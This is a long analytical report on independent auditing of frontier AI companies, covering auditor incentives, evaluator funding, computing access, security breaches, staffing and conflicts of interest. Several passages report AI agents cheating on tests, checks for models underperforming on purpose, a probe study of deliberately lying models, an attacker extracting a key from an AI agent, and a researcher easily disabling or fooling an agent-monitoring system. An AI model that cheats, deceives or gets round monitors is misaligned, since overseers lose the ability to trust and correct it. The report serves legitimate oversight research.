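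To test whether borrowers with more to lose were simply better at hiding bad news, Herpfer and Maturana looked at borrowers hit by a sudden crash in commodity prices, which everyone could see. They found the same pattern. They also found little change between 2001 and 2016, even though both agencies had settled with the US government over inflated ratings of mortgage securities. *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* (deHaan, 2016) notes that those ratings greatly underestimated the risk of default before July 2007, and that the mass downgrades that followed helped set off the financial crisis.

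The banks that made the loans seem to have known about the bias, since they charged more interest where the agency's conflict of interest was greater. Investors who bought the loans later, such as mutual funds, mostly did not allow for it. Readers of an AI company's published audit summary are more like these later investors than the banks, so they may also fail to allow for an auditor's bias.

Having someone else pay the auditor can also change the direction of the bias without removing it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research in which people rating companies for investors tended to give ratings that suited those investors' positions. This bias was weaker when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the rating. An AI auditor working for an insurer or a campaigning donor might be too harsh for similar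 reasons.

### Does reputation keep auditors honest?

Defenders of the usual arrangement reply that an auditor depends on its reputation, because clients have no reason to buy its reports if readers stop believing them. In the worked example, this makes the damage from exposure much larger, because an auditor caught hiding one fault could lose all its clients. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the nonprofit Fathom, applies similar reasoning to AI. Fathom wants a competitive market of licensed verifiers, in which AI companies volunteer for checks because passing them earns trust.

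Evidence from Gujarat offers some support. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired themselves. Fifteen underreported pollution on average, seven of them by a statistically significant amount, and the worst was off by 1.5 standard deviations. But a few were accurate and still found clients. Firms at the 75th percentile of accuracy were paid about 12% more per audit than firms at the 25th, and their clients received 22% fewer costly sanctions, such as closure orders. Duflo and colleagues think that cleaner plants hired reputable auditors to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide. The evidence is thin because it covers only 17 firms, and the difference in audit pay could be due to chance.

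This niche existed because the head of the regulator knew which auditors were good, and because the regulator's opinion could lead to a plant losing its electricity. Reputation encourages careful auditing when someone with power over the client can tell a careful auditor from a lenient one. Otherwise clients will prefer auditors known for leniency, as most clients in Gujarat evidently did. The auditor must also care more about its future business than about its current client, which is harder for a small firm with one large customer.

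Duflo and colleagues point out that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without a regulator's supervision. Having only a few large auditors should help, since each has more future business to protect. But the rating agencies still favoured the clients who paid them most, even though they had famous names, a century of history and few competitors, and defaults eventually showed which ratings had been wrong. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen also had a good reputation to lose when it approved Enron's books.

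### How much of this applies to AI?

Auditors of frontier AI will have very few possible clients. If the Illinois law covers between five and ten companies in 2028, an auditor with two of them would lose half its business by offending one. It might also worry about offending the others, whose executives will read its reports and may be looking for an auditor the next year. By contrast, a pollution auditor in Gujarat who lost one plant as a client could look for work at hundreds more. But competent AI auditors are scarce too, so a company that dismisses one may struggle to find an equally good replacement. That gives a good auditor some bargaining power, but only if the rules require a good auditor. The accord sets no qualifications, so a signatory could replace a demanding auditor with a less capable one and still keep its promise.

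Random assignment would be possible with so few AI companies, but harder to run than it is for pollution audits. A pollution auditor needs about a day at the plant per visit, while an AI auditor may need months to learn a company's systems. Changing auditors every year would lose much of that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know the client takes a lot of work. In the worked example, a long assignment that the company cannot end or renew would keep most of the benefit of random assignment.

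Rechecking the auditor's work is a bigger obstacle. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same pipe a few days later and compare the two readings. For parts of an AI audit, a second team could do something similar. It could rerun a test on the same version of a model, if the company has kept that version and grants access to it, or check the logs to see whether a safeguard was switched on. But an auditor's most important conclusions will often be judgements, such as whether a company's precautions are adequate. Two honest experts can disagree about those, and there is no numerical limit like Gujarat's 150 milligrams per cubic metre to judge them against. A lenient auditor can therefore call a weakness "an area for improvement" without falsifying any data.

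The most serious faults may also stay hidden for years, because a model can have dangerous flaws without causing a disaster. If this lowers the chance of exposure in the worked example from 10% to 2%, the expected penalty falls from $3 million to $600,000, and the auditor has even more reason to keep quiet. The FRONTIER Act would counter this incentive by putting a careless verifier's licence at risk. However, AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would still typically choose and pay their verifiers under this bill and similar schemes.

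Companies also need a reason to respond to honest reports. Gujarat's worst polluters cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down, but the fines in Illinois are tiny compared with a large AI company's revenue. Better incentives for auditors might therefore make reports on AI companies more accurate without making the companies much safer, unless investors, customers or officials act on them.

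The expected pressure did not prevail in at least one case. Two months after METR publicly criticised Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic gave METR more access than it had ever had. A company that wants people to believe its safety claims can benefit from a critical evaluator, just as the cleaner plants in Gujarat benefited from accurate auditors. But Anthropic made that choice itself and could choose differently after a more damaging finding. Bias is also hard to detect from a few audits. Researchers found it in Gujarat only by comparing many reports with independent readings, and in the bond market only by comparing the same agency's decisions across many clients. Nobody yet has enough AI audits to make either comparison.

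## Do evaluators have enough money and computing power?

METR has been raising money faster than it can hire. It secured about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, had already said that METR was short of talent, not money. Its first large grant had come only in October 2024, when METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from donors brought together by TED, the conference organisation.

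Donors may pay their commitments over several years, so the total is not a yearly budget. Fortune reported that in January 2026 AVERI, which promotes frontier AI auditing but does no audits itself, was trying to raise $13 million to employ 14 people for two years. That is about $464,000 per person per year. As a rough estimate, METR's 35 or so employees would cost $16 million a year at that rate, and $71 million would last more than four years. The money will probably run out sooner, because METR wants to grow and has security and testing costs that a think tank does not.

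Other evaluators have less. Transluce aimed to raise $11 million for the year in *Fund scalable democratic oversight of AI*, an appeal to donors from around the end of 2025. It planned to spend about 60% of the money on expanding its research, including a tenfold increase in its computing budget. Only about 15%, or about $1.65 million if it raised the full amount, was for evaluating new models and urgent risks such as manipulation.

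Apollo Research began with a grant of about $1.5 million in June 2023, listed in Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a business with a stated public purpose alongside profit. It had raised money from investors but did not say how much.

| Evaluator | Latest figure | Kinds of income | Source |
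|---|---|---|---|
| METR | About $71 million in commitments over six months (2026) | Donations, British government support, a small EU contract, free computing | Business Standard; METR |
| Transluce | Target of $11 million for the year (around the end of 2025) | Mostly donations; about 20% earned | Transluce |
| AVERI | $7.5 million raised towards $13 million for two years (January 2026) | Donations | Fortune |
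| Apollo Research | Investment of undisclosed size (January 2026) | Investors, commercial work, some donations | Apollo Research |

Governments fund the public bodies. The UK AI Security Institute began as a taskforce in 2023 with £100 million, and in 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American institute that became CAISI. Both sums predate the bodies' current names, so they are a poor guide to current budgets. The EU AI Office draws on the European Commission's budget and pays outside organisations, including METR and Transluce, for some of its expertise.

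### Where the money comes from

Donations keep an evaluator from depending on the companies it tests, but raising them takes time. Apollo Research wrote in its *18-month update* (2024) that it had about nine months' money in reserve. Its leaders were spending so much time on fundraising that their technical work and management suffered. They wanted donors to make long-term, seven-figure commitments, partly to pay better salaries. An evaluator with nine months of money can test a model before release, but promising to follow one company for three years would be risky.

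Fees can grow with demand, and Apollo gave this as its main reason for becoming a business. It already had commercial contracts with governments and frontier AI companies in 2024. It is now building tools to monitor AI coding agents, which it could sell to some of the same companies it evaluates. Transluce hopes to build a sustainable business from its own earnings and use donations for public-interest work that customers won't fund.

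Some industry money reaches evaluators indirectly through the AI Safety Fund, which pools money from companies and philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier AI companies, lists Apollo in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* among 11 recipients who shared more than $5 million. A pooled grant ties the recipient less closely to any one company than a fee does. But the average grant was somewhat over $450,000, which would pay for about one person for a year at AVERI's rate.

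### How much testing is enough?

All these sums are tiny compared with what the companies spend. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* put spending on data centres and chips to train more powerful models at hundreds of billions of dollars. Even if the total is only $200 billion, METR's $71 million is less than 0.04% of it.

The comparison shows that the industry could easily afford more outside checking, and that no evaluator could train its own frontier model to find out how a company's training choices affected the result. But it is weak evidence of whether evaluators can do their job, since an auditor doesn't need to rebuild what it examines. An accounting firm, for example, checks a bank with a small fraction of the bank's money.

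A company's safety spending is a closer comparison. During one week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic called this a conservative estimate and did not give a dollar figure. Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion or more in its plan with Accenture, which comes to at least $200 million a year, nearly three times what METR raised in its six months.

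What an evaluator needs depends on what it is looking for. In one METR study, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs. A few dozen runs like this are affordable. Rare behaviour is much more expensive to find. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

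1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

An evaluator needs about 3/p runs for a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, where p is the probability that the fault appears in any one run. Catching a model that sabotages one task in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 runs. These would cost $30,000 at $10 each, but $30 million at $10,000 each. At the higher price, looking for one fault in one model would cost the equivalent of more than 40% of METR's commitments. As AI agents take on longer tasks, each run uses more computing power, so this kind of testing becomes more expensive even if the price of computing stays the same.

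Companies have records of far more runs than an evaluator could pay for. Business Today reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its internal agents in August 2026, and that a monitoring system had blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 decisions from a single month. Some will be false alarms, but an evaluator who can read them gets examples that would be very expensive to produce independently.

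### The free credits

METR uses the free computing credits it gets from AI companies for research and engineering as well as evaluations. According to The Indian Express, the companies give METR the credits in exchange for help testing their models, which makes the arrangement look more like payment in kind than a gift.

A theft in March 2026 gave an idea of how much these credits are worth. METR (2026) reported that one of its researchers had put an AI-written app on the public internet, with a fault that silently disabled the login. An attacker found the site and asked an AI agent running on it for the key to METR's account with a model developer. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 of credits that the developer had given METR for free. The key worked only for publicly available models, and METR believes the attacker took no confidential information.

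METR did not notice the theft sooner because it was used to running very large tests and seeing odd error messages. It received no bills and could not set a spending limit on the key. The stolen use came to about $200,000 a week, or more than $10 million a year at that rate. If that much extra use could go unnoticed among METR's ordinary work, its own use is probably worth millions of dollars a year at the prices other customers pay. The developer's cost would be lower than the list price, so a company can give an evaluator something very valuable at modest expense.

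METR could pay for some of this itself now that it has more money. Donors will also fund computing directly. For example, *Funders*, from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, lists a $600,000 grant for computing in July 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. That is about what METR lost in three weeks.

But buying credits would end the dependence only for models that are on sale. Evaluators also need unreleased models and versions without safeguards, which only the developer can supply. OpenAI is to provide both the models and the computing power for Apollo's assessment of it, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by thezvi. A company can therefore slow an evaluator down without refusing it anything, for example by limiting how many tests it can run at once.

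### The cost of keeping secrets

Access to secret material also makes an evaluator a target for hackers. In May 2026, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it. The hackers seemed to want money, and may have hoped to get into frontier models through METR's accounts. METR watched them use AI agents to look for weaknesses in its public systems, try stolen passwords and send deceptive messages to staff.

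During the same period, METR had accidentally left a way into a database of unpublished results. The database was supposed to cover only public models, but it also held some sensitive output from non-public ones. An outside security researcher found the flaw and reported it for a reward. The hackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had worked out how to exploit it.

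METR shut down nearly all its public services while it investigated, and cut its staff's access to sensitive data. It has since hired a security lead, planned to recruit a full-time security engineer, and bought more help from Calif, a security consultancy. METR did not publish the cost. At AVERI's average cost per person, the two posts alone would cost about $930,000 a year.

An evaluator with $71 million can manage that, but one with five employees needs much the same protection, because hackers are interested in what it can access. An evaluator with poor security can also lose its access, since companies already cite trade secrets and privacy as reasons to withhold it. Security may therefore be the expense most likely to keep small evaluators out of confidential work.

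### Can more testing make up for less access?

If a company won't show an evaluator the inside of its model, the evaluator might hope to compensate by testing it more. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how far this works. They trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do an auditor's job, and varied what it had to work with:

- **Access** began with only the model's answer. The next level added a measure of the model's confidence, such as the probabilities it gave to words. Further levels added its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between question and answer, beginning with the one nearest the answer.
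- **Data** was the number of queries to the model that the probe could learn from.
- **Computing power** was the size of the probe, measured in parameters, the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns.

The researchers trained the probe 64 times at each combination of access (a), data (d) and computing power (c), and scored it on cases where they knew the right answer. P(a, d, c) is the best score at each combination, and combinations with the same P are equally useful to the auditor. Joining them on a chart gives a contour line, which shows how many extra queries would make up for losing access to a layer. If no number of queries would make up for it, the layer has no substitute.

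Goyal and colleagues use "computing power" in an unusually narrow sense. The tokens METR uses to run a company's model would mostly count as data, because they go toward queries. The finding that computing power matters little therefore means that a bigger probe helps little, not that evaluators can manage with fewer tokens.

In the first task, the probe had to measure bias by estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people, using between 4 and 100 queries. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data to sort cases into two categories. Extra queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for probes with at least 10,000 parameters, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10. More access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because an auditor can measure the gap by collecting enough of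 the model's answers.

In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by swapping the model's response to the requested case for its response to a similar case, chosen to reverse the answer. The probe had to detect these swaps in 1,500 small classifiers. Its score was the probability that it would rank a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

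With only the model's answers, the probe scored about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had. Adding the confidence measure raised the average score by 0.08, and adding the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer, which is closest to the original case, added 0.05, bringing the average to only about 0.69. More queries helped once the probe had access to the model's internals, but there was little gain beyond about 100 per model.

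The third task used real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. All four are open-weight, so anyone can download them and examine their internal workings. The probe classified each reply as a lie or not. Its training data included replies from models that were told to deceive and then answered incorrectly a question they could otherwise get right. The scoring was the same as for manipulation.

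| What the probe could use | Average lie-detection score |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many transcripts almost made up for a missing hidden layer. One layer was nearly enough, since each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. The number of extra transcripts needed to offset a missing layer varied between models, and for Mistral extra transcripts could fully replace the hidden layers.

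These high scores depended on knowing what kind of lie to look for. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lies absent from the probe's training data. Training on more transcripts often made scores on these unfamiliar lies worse, probably because the probe had learned the peculiarities of its training examples. A well-funded evaluator could likewise test very thoroughly for the wrong kind of deception.

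Across the three tasks, more testing can replace access to the model's internals when the model's answers already contain the evidence and the auditor only needs more of it, but not when the evidence is missing from the answers, as with the cheating developer. An auditor with reason to distrust the company therefore has the strongest case for looking inside the model, but the company may be least willing to let that auditor in.

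The exact numbers should not guide a real contract. The audits were simulated. Two tested classifiers with five inputs, and the third used existing transcripts from open-weight models much less capable than today's frontier systems. The contour charts show the best of the 64 attempts, which makes the results look better, although a better-designed probe might do more with the same resources. The experiments also left out training data, internal documents, logs and the length of the audit, which matter a great deal when auditing a company's conduct.

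### What more money would buy

The audits themselves need not be very expensive. thezvi reports that Apollo's assessment of OpenAI will involve a team of six for four months, or two person-years of work. At AVERI's rate, that would cost about $930,000, excluding computing power. One such assessment a year for each of eight companies would cost about $7.4 million. A full audit of a company's safety practices would be much bigger, but even if it cost ten times as much, auditing all eight companies would cost about $74 million a year, little more than METR raised in six months.

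More money would help small evaluators most. It could pay for security staff, repeated tests of released models and a reserve that lets them plan beyond the next grant. METR could replace some of its free credits by buying computing power that no AI company can withdraw. More money would do less to ease the shortage of qualified people, at least in the next year or two.

A larger budget doesn't give an evaluator access to a model that a company keeps on its own machines. Goyal and colleagues point out, for example, that METR and Redwood could not query the main model involved when they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. For unreleased models, an evaluator needs a contract or a law that entitles it to both access and a set amount of computing power, because permission to test a model is of little use if the company allows only a handful of runs.

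## Do evaluators have enough people with the right skills?

METR has the money to employ far more people than it can find. Beth Barnes told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that METR would ideally be many times its size, but that there weren't enough researchers to hire. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage already limited how many questions METR could study, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. In September, Business Standard described the slow growth in the number of qualified people as METR's most immediate concern.

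How serious the shortage is depends on which people an audit needs, because some are much scarcer than others.

### The skills an audit needs

Machine-learning engineers run a model through thousands of tasks and work out whether a low score comes from a weak model or a broken test. Specialists in experiment design then judge whether the result is meaningful. For example, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and objected that a survey of how staff used the models had too small a sample, overly coarse questions and a misleading framing. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

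Biologists and chemists judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon or only repeats textbook material. Security specialists check how well the company guards its models, and protect the evaluator's own systems. Interviewers find out what the company's documents leave out, and need to know which documents to ask for. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of an internal team's critique of its risk report.

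Professional auditors bring assurance skills. They decide in advance how much evidence a conclusion needs, record their work so that someone else can repeat it, and limit their opinion to what the evidence supports.

| Skill | Bodies that have it | Bodies that tend to lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineering | METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire, UK AI Security Institute | General assurance firms |
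| Experiment design | METR, Apollo Research, UK AI Security Institute | General assurance firms |
| Security | Security companies, government agencies | Small nonprofits |
| Biology and chemistry | SecureBio, government laboratories | Most other evaluators |
| Interviewing and document review | Accountancy firms, regulators; METR increasingly | Groups that only test models |
| Professional assurance | Accountancy and certification firms | Research nonprofits |

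Commercial assurance firms mainly lack expertise in frontier models. General auditing experience doesn't teach people to notice when a model is deliberately doing badly on a test, which is presumably why Faculty leads Accenture's team at Anthropic.

Research nonprofits have the opposite weakness. METR has a conflict-of-interest policy, and its *Careers* mentions that METR has contributed to standards for evaluation methods. But its staff are mostly researchers, who are used to choosing interesting questions. An auditor also has to answer dull ones, such as whether a company reviewed its list of authorised users on time.

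Audits of a company's governance and security are easier to staff than tests of its models, which need the people in shortest supply. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, match each kind of AI audit to the people it requires: compliance auditors for governance, security professionals for defences, and machine-learning engineers and subject experts for models. Other industries have audited governance and security for decades, so Stein and colleagues think private firms could do that work under public supervision.

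### Pay and the size of teams

METR had about 35 employees when Barnes gave the interview. An earlier METR job advert, *Operations Lead*, described a team of about 25. In late November 2026, METR listed 25 technical and seven operations staff on its website, besides its leaders and policy staff. The UK AI Security Institute is much larger, with more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU AI Office had around 125 employees that year, but many were lawyers and policy officials.

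METR offered $250,000 to $450,000 for one research post in 2026, or more for an exceptional candidate. It wanted someone who could judge colleagues' work on several different problems and catch mistakes early, which takes years of experience. METR's highest advertised salary was $503,000. It calls its salaries competitive with those at the top AI companies, but its president, Chris Painter, acknowledged that it can't offer shares. Shares in AI companies could be worth a lot. In November, KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reported that Anthropic was preparing what might be the largest stock market flotation ever.

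Pay for the most sought-after researchers is far higher. In a June 2025 post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff*, an investor said Meta was offering more than $2 million a year. Realtid's *Hoppade av OpenAI för att starta rival*, a 2026 Swedish report, describes some offers from AI companies as worth several billion kronor over several years, or hundreds of millions of dollars. No evaluator could match that, though few of the people METR wants to hire will have such an offer.

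Pay alone doesn't determine where researchers work, since Meta was still losing them to OpenAI and Anthropic. METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), which covers March to June, credits "strong interest from candidates" for new researchers from leading PhD programmes, and says METR also hired an experienced chief operating officer. METR therefore seems to lack people who meet its standard, and perhaps senior staff to supervise them, more than it lacks applicants. Painter expects that clear regulation would persuade more employees of AI companies to join and that the field could then grow very quickly, but nobody can test this until the audits become compulsory.

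### People or access?

METR used to consider companies' reluctance to share access and information a bigger obstacle than its own capacity or expertise, though it acknowledged that it was too small to promise every leading company a thorough evaluation at short notice. One METR employee could, for example, observe a company's processes or review a draft safety policy, which would take less work than a full evaluation. METR also thought it would be misleading for a company to say that it would welcome outside checks but that nobody was able to do them.

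The two views are compatible if the main obstacle has shifted from access to staffing. A small team could keep up when companies gave it little access. METR now has six people inside Anthropic alone, and its 25 technical staff could fill only four such teams, even if they stopped all other work. Each new offer of access increases the need for staff. Access also remains a limit, since METR still did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's systems in its latest assessment.

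The work is also becoming more labour-intensive. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Their update on public models alone had 11 contributors, including eight of METR's 25 listed technical staff.

### Can six people audit a frontier company?

Jacob Krell, quoted in Global Security Mag, objected to METR's arrangement at Anthropic because "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the team to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Krell replied that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

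To estimate roughly what six people could do in a month, suppose each works eight hours a day for 20 days, or 960 hours in total. The division of time and the pace of work below are also assumptions.

| Work | Hours | Assumed pace | Output in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | 320 | 20 pages an hour | 6,400 pages |
| Building new tests | 160 | 80 hours each | 2 tests |
| Running existing tests and checking the results | 160 | 20 hours each | 8 tests |
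| Interviews, with preparation and notes | 60 | 4 hours each | 15 interviews |
| Meetings, security procedures and writing | 260 | – | – |

If 1,000 of the company's employees each wrote 10 pages a week relevant to safety, they would produce 40,000 pages in the same four weeks. The team could read 16% of them, with no time left for the records of the company's AI agents. Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about 21,000 agent decisions in August 2026, and reading about them at two minutes each would take about 700 hours.

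Real assessments have been slower than this. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks assessing whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed model performance, computing power, staffing and staff surveys. At that pace, one team would answer fewer than five such questions a year, and would need more than two years to cover the ten topics in the safety framework that Illinois requires. Many of those topics should be easier to assess, because checking whether a company followed its own rule takes less research than explaining why its rate of progress changed.

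A larger team wouldn't have settled every question either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to read it.

### What sampling can and cannot do

The usual reply to Krell is that auditors never read everything. An accountant checks a sample of a company's transactions, and an evaluator can do the same with an AI company's records. As with test runs, if a team checks 300 random records and finds no instance of a fault, it can be 95% confident that the fault occurs in fewer than about 1% of all the records, provided it would recognise the fault. This holds whether the company has 100,000 records or a billion.

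But 1% of a billion is 10 million, which would be far too many if the fault were an attempt to break out of a test environment. Random sampling is also a poor way to find a single important document. In the example above, a team that read 6,400 of the 40,000 pages at random would have a 16% chance of seeing any particular page. Auditors therefore concentrate on the riskiest areas and follow up on what they hear in interviews. This makes them more likely to find a serious problem, but they can no longer use the simple formula to say how common such problems are elsewhere.

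Krell anticipated this reply. In security audits of large organisations, Krell had seen two auditors find real faults in the areas they had time to reach, while the rest was "sampling error dressed up as assurance". This criticism is fair when an auditor examines part of a company and gives an opinion on all of it, but it is weaker when the auditor says which parts it examined, as Apollo has promised to do at OpenAI.

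Small teams have already made important findings. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. In another case, one METR researcher working inside Anthropic needed only modest effort to disable or fool the software that monitors the company's AI agents.

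One such finding is enough to show that a safeguard is weak. To conclude that a company has no serious weaknesses, an auditor would have to look almost everywhere one might be. Six people can do useful work finding weak safeguards at a frontier company, but they cannot give general assurance about the company in a month, and probably not in a year.

### Can AI tools make up the difference?

AI can already do some of an evaluator's work. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped establish that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose, and exposed many cases of cheating. By early 2026, METR had found that AI agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. That should make it much faster to build and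 run tests. METR has also released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at very large scale, and at least one government unit uses it.

In the worked example, a tool that sorted documents ten times as fast as people read would get through all 40,000 pages, but the team would still have to decide what to look for and what the results meant. The agents METR studied in early 2026 were markedly weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an opponent. An auditor needs both skills when a company or a model may be hiding something. The agents also cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did repeatedly on METR's harder tests, so an evaluator that used a similar model as an assistant would have to check its work.

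People can misjudge how much AI tools help them. In an experiment with the tools of early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI, even though they believed it had made them faster. AI has improved so much since then that the 19% figure no longer applies, but evaluators should still measure how much time AI saves them before they decide to hire fewer people.

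Auditors in particular face a further difficulty, because the best models belong to the companies they are examining. An evaluator that used Claude to review Anthropic's records would be trusting the product it was there to check. It could repeat the work with a rival's model, but Anthropic might not allow its secrets to leave its own systems.

### How many people do other regulators employ?

Stein and colleagues looked for an answer in nine existing auditing regimes, eight American and one European. The regimes include aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants. For seven of the nine, the researchers estimated how many people the public body employed for auditing, then scaled each number to an industry with revenue of $25 billion, their figure for generative AI in the United States in 2024.

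| What the public body oversees | Auditing staff | Scaled to a $25 billion industry | Share with technical roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | 40–60% |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | 70–90% |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | 70–90% |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | Under 30 | 250–400 | 70–90% |
| Financial securities | 30 | Under 30 | 0–20% |
| Telecoms devices | Under 30 | Under 30 | 20–40% |
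| Accounting | Under 30 | Under 30 | 70–90% |

Public bodies needed more staff when they did the auditing themselves, as in aviation, than when they supervised private auditors. They tended to do it themselves when failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, claims were expensive to verify and the information was sensitive. They were also more involved in industries with only a few large companies. Frontier AI has few companies and may rank high on all the other factors, so Stein and colleagues infer that a government body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the European Union would need hundreds of auditing staff.

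They call these estimates rough, and the scaling is the weakest part. Scaling raises the nuclear cybersecurity figure from 40 people to as many as 2,000, which implies that the original industry was worth only $500 million to $800 million. An AI company also doesn't need twice as many auditors when its sales double. The accounting figure looks low, because the board that oversees American audit firms has had several hundred employees. The count presumably leaves most of them out.

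Another of their estimates is similar but doesn't rely on revenue. They assume collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. If eight companies each needed a dozen people for each of four threats, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control, the total would be 384. A biologist could test several companies' models in turn, so the real number might be much lower. Even a quarter of 384 would be 96 people, nearly four times METR's technical staff.

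### How governments can hire

Governments struggle to pay what these people can earn elsewhere. American law caps most civil servants' salaries at a little under $200,000, less than the bottom of METR's range for a researcher. Britain has partly avoided this problem by paying an allowance for technical skills on top of the ordinary civil service salary. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute advertised technical posts at up to £145,000 (about $190,000), and the allowance made up more than half of that maximum. Even the maximum is far below METR's best offers. But the institute still built one of the largest teams in the field, so some people will evidently accept less money for public work.

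A secondment, in which an employer lends someone to the government, avoids the government pay scale if the employer keeps paying the salary. In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities and certain nonprofits, but not companies, lend staff to federal agencies for up to two years, extendable to four. The European Commission similarly borrows experts from national governments. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies also keep a pool of accredited specialists from universities and industry, with contracts agreed in advance so that the specialists can start quickly when a new model or threat appears. Specialists from industry may have ties to the companies they would examine.

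Borrowing experts gets a government started sooner, but it doesn't increase the total number of experts. For a lasting increase, evaluators need to train people who have never audited an AI company. Stein and colleagues recommend that public institutes build their expertise by carrying out audits themselves. Experienced staff would have to supervise the newcomers and would at first have less time for their own audits.

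## How close are evaluators to the companies they examine?

Most people who know enough to evaluate a frontier AI company have worked at one or could. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes writes that companies' arguments that their models are safe increasingly depend on details of training, so METR needs staff who might otherwise work at those companies.

An evaluator may have worked at the company, hope for a job there, own shares in it, rely on donors who own shares in it, or have friends there who hold the same beliefs about AI. Each kind of tie can bias findings in a different way and takes different evidence to detect, though a tie doesn't prove that a finding is wrong.

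### Past and future jobs

Barnes worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before founding METR, whose staff also include former Anthropic employees, according to the Argentine report *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* in El Destape. Goodfire's team includes founding members of the interpretability efforts at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Former employees know how a company works and which of its assurances to doubt. They may also have absorbed its assumptions, such as which risks are too far-fetched to test, or still feel loyal to old colleagues. A grievance would instead bias them against the company. TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* reports that Barnes, who had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees, left in 2022 partly because the field needed a neutral body to develop evaluations. An evaluator could check for either bias by giving the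 same evidence to former employees and to colleagues who had never worked at the company, then comparing their conclusions.

An evaluator's hope of a future job is harder to detect, because the evaluator may not have told anyone. One theory among economists is that evaluators may go easy on a company to please a future employer, and another is that they may work harder to show off the skills employers want. Studies of other professions support both theories.

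*Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) studied credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. It compared each analyst's ratings with another agency's ratings of the same companies. Before the analysts changed jobs, their ratings of their future employers rose relative to the other agency's, but their ratings of other companies did not.

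*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found a similar pattern when it matched decisions at the US Patent and Trademark Office with the examiners' later jobs. Examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them, and were more lenient towards other firms they might have wanted to join. The effect was strongest in years when those firms were hiring. Later patents cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had let weaker applications through.

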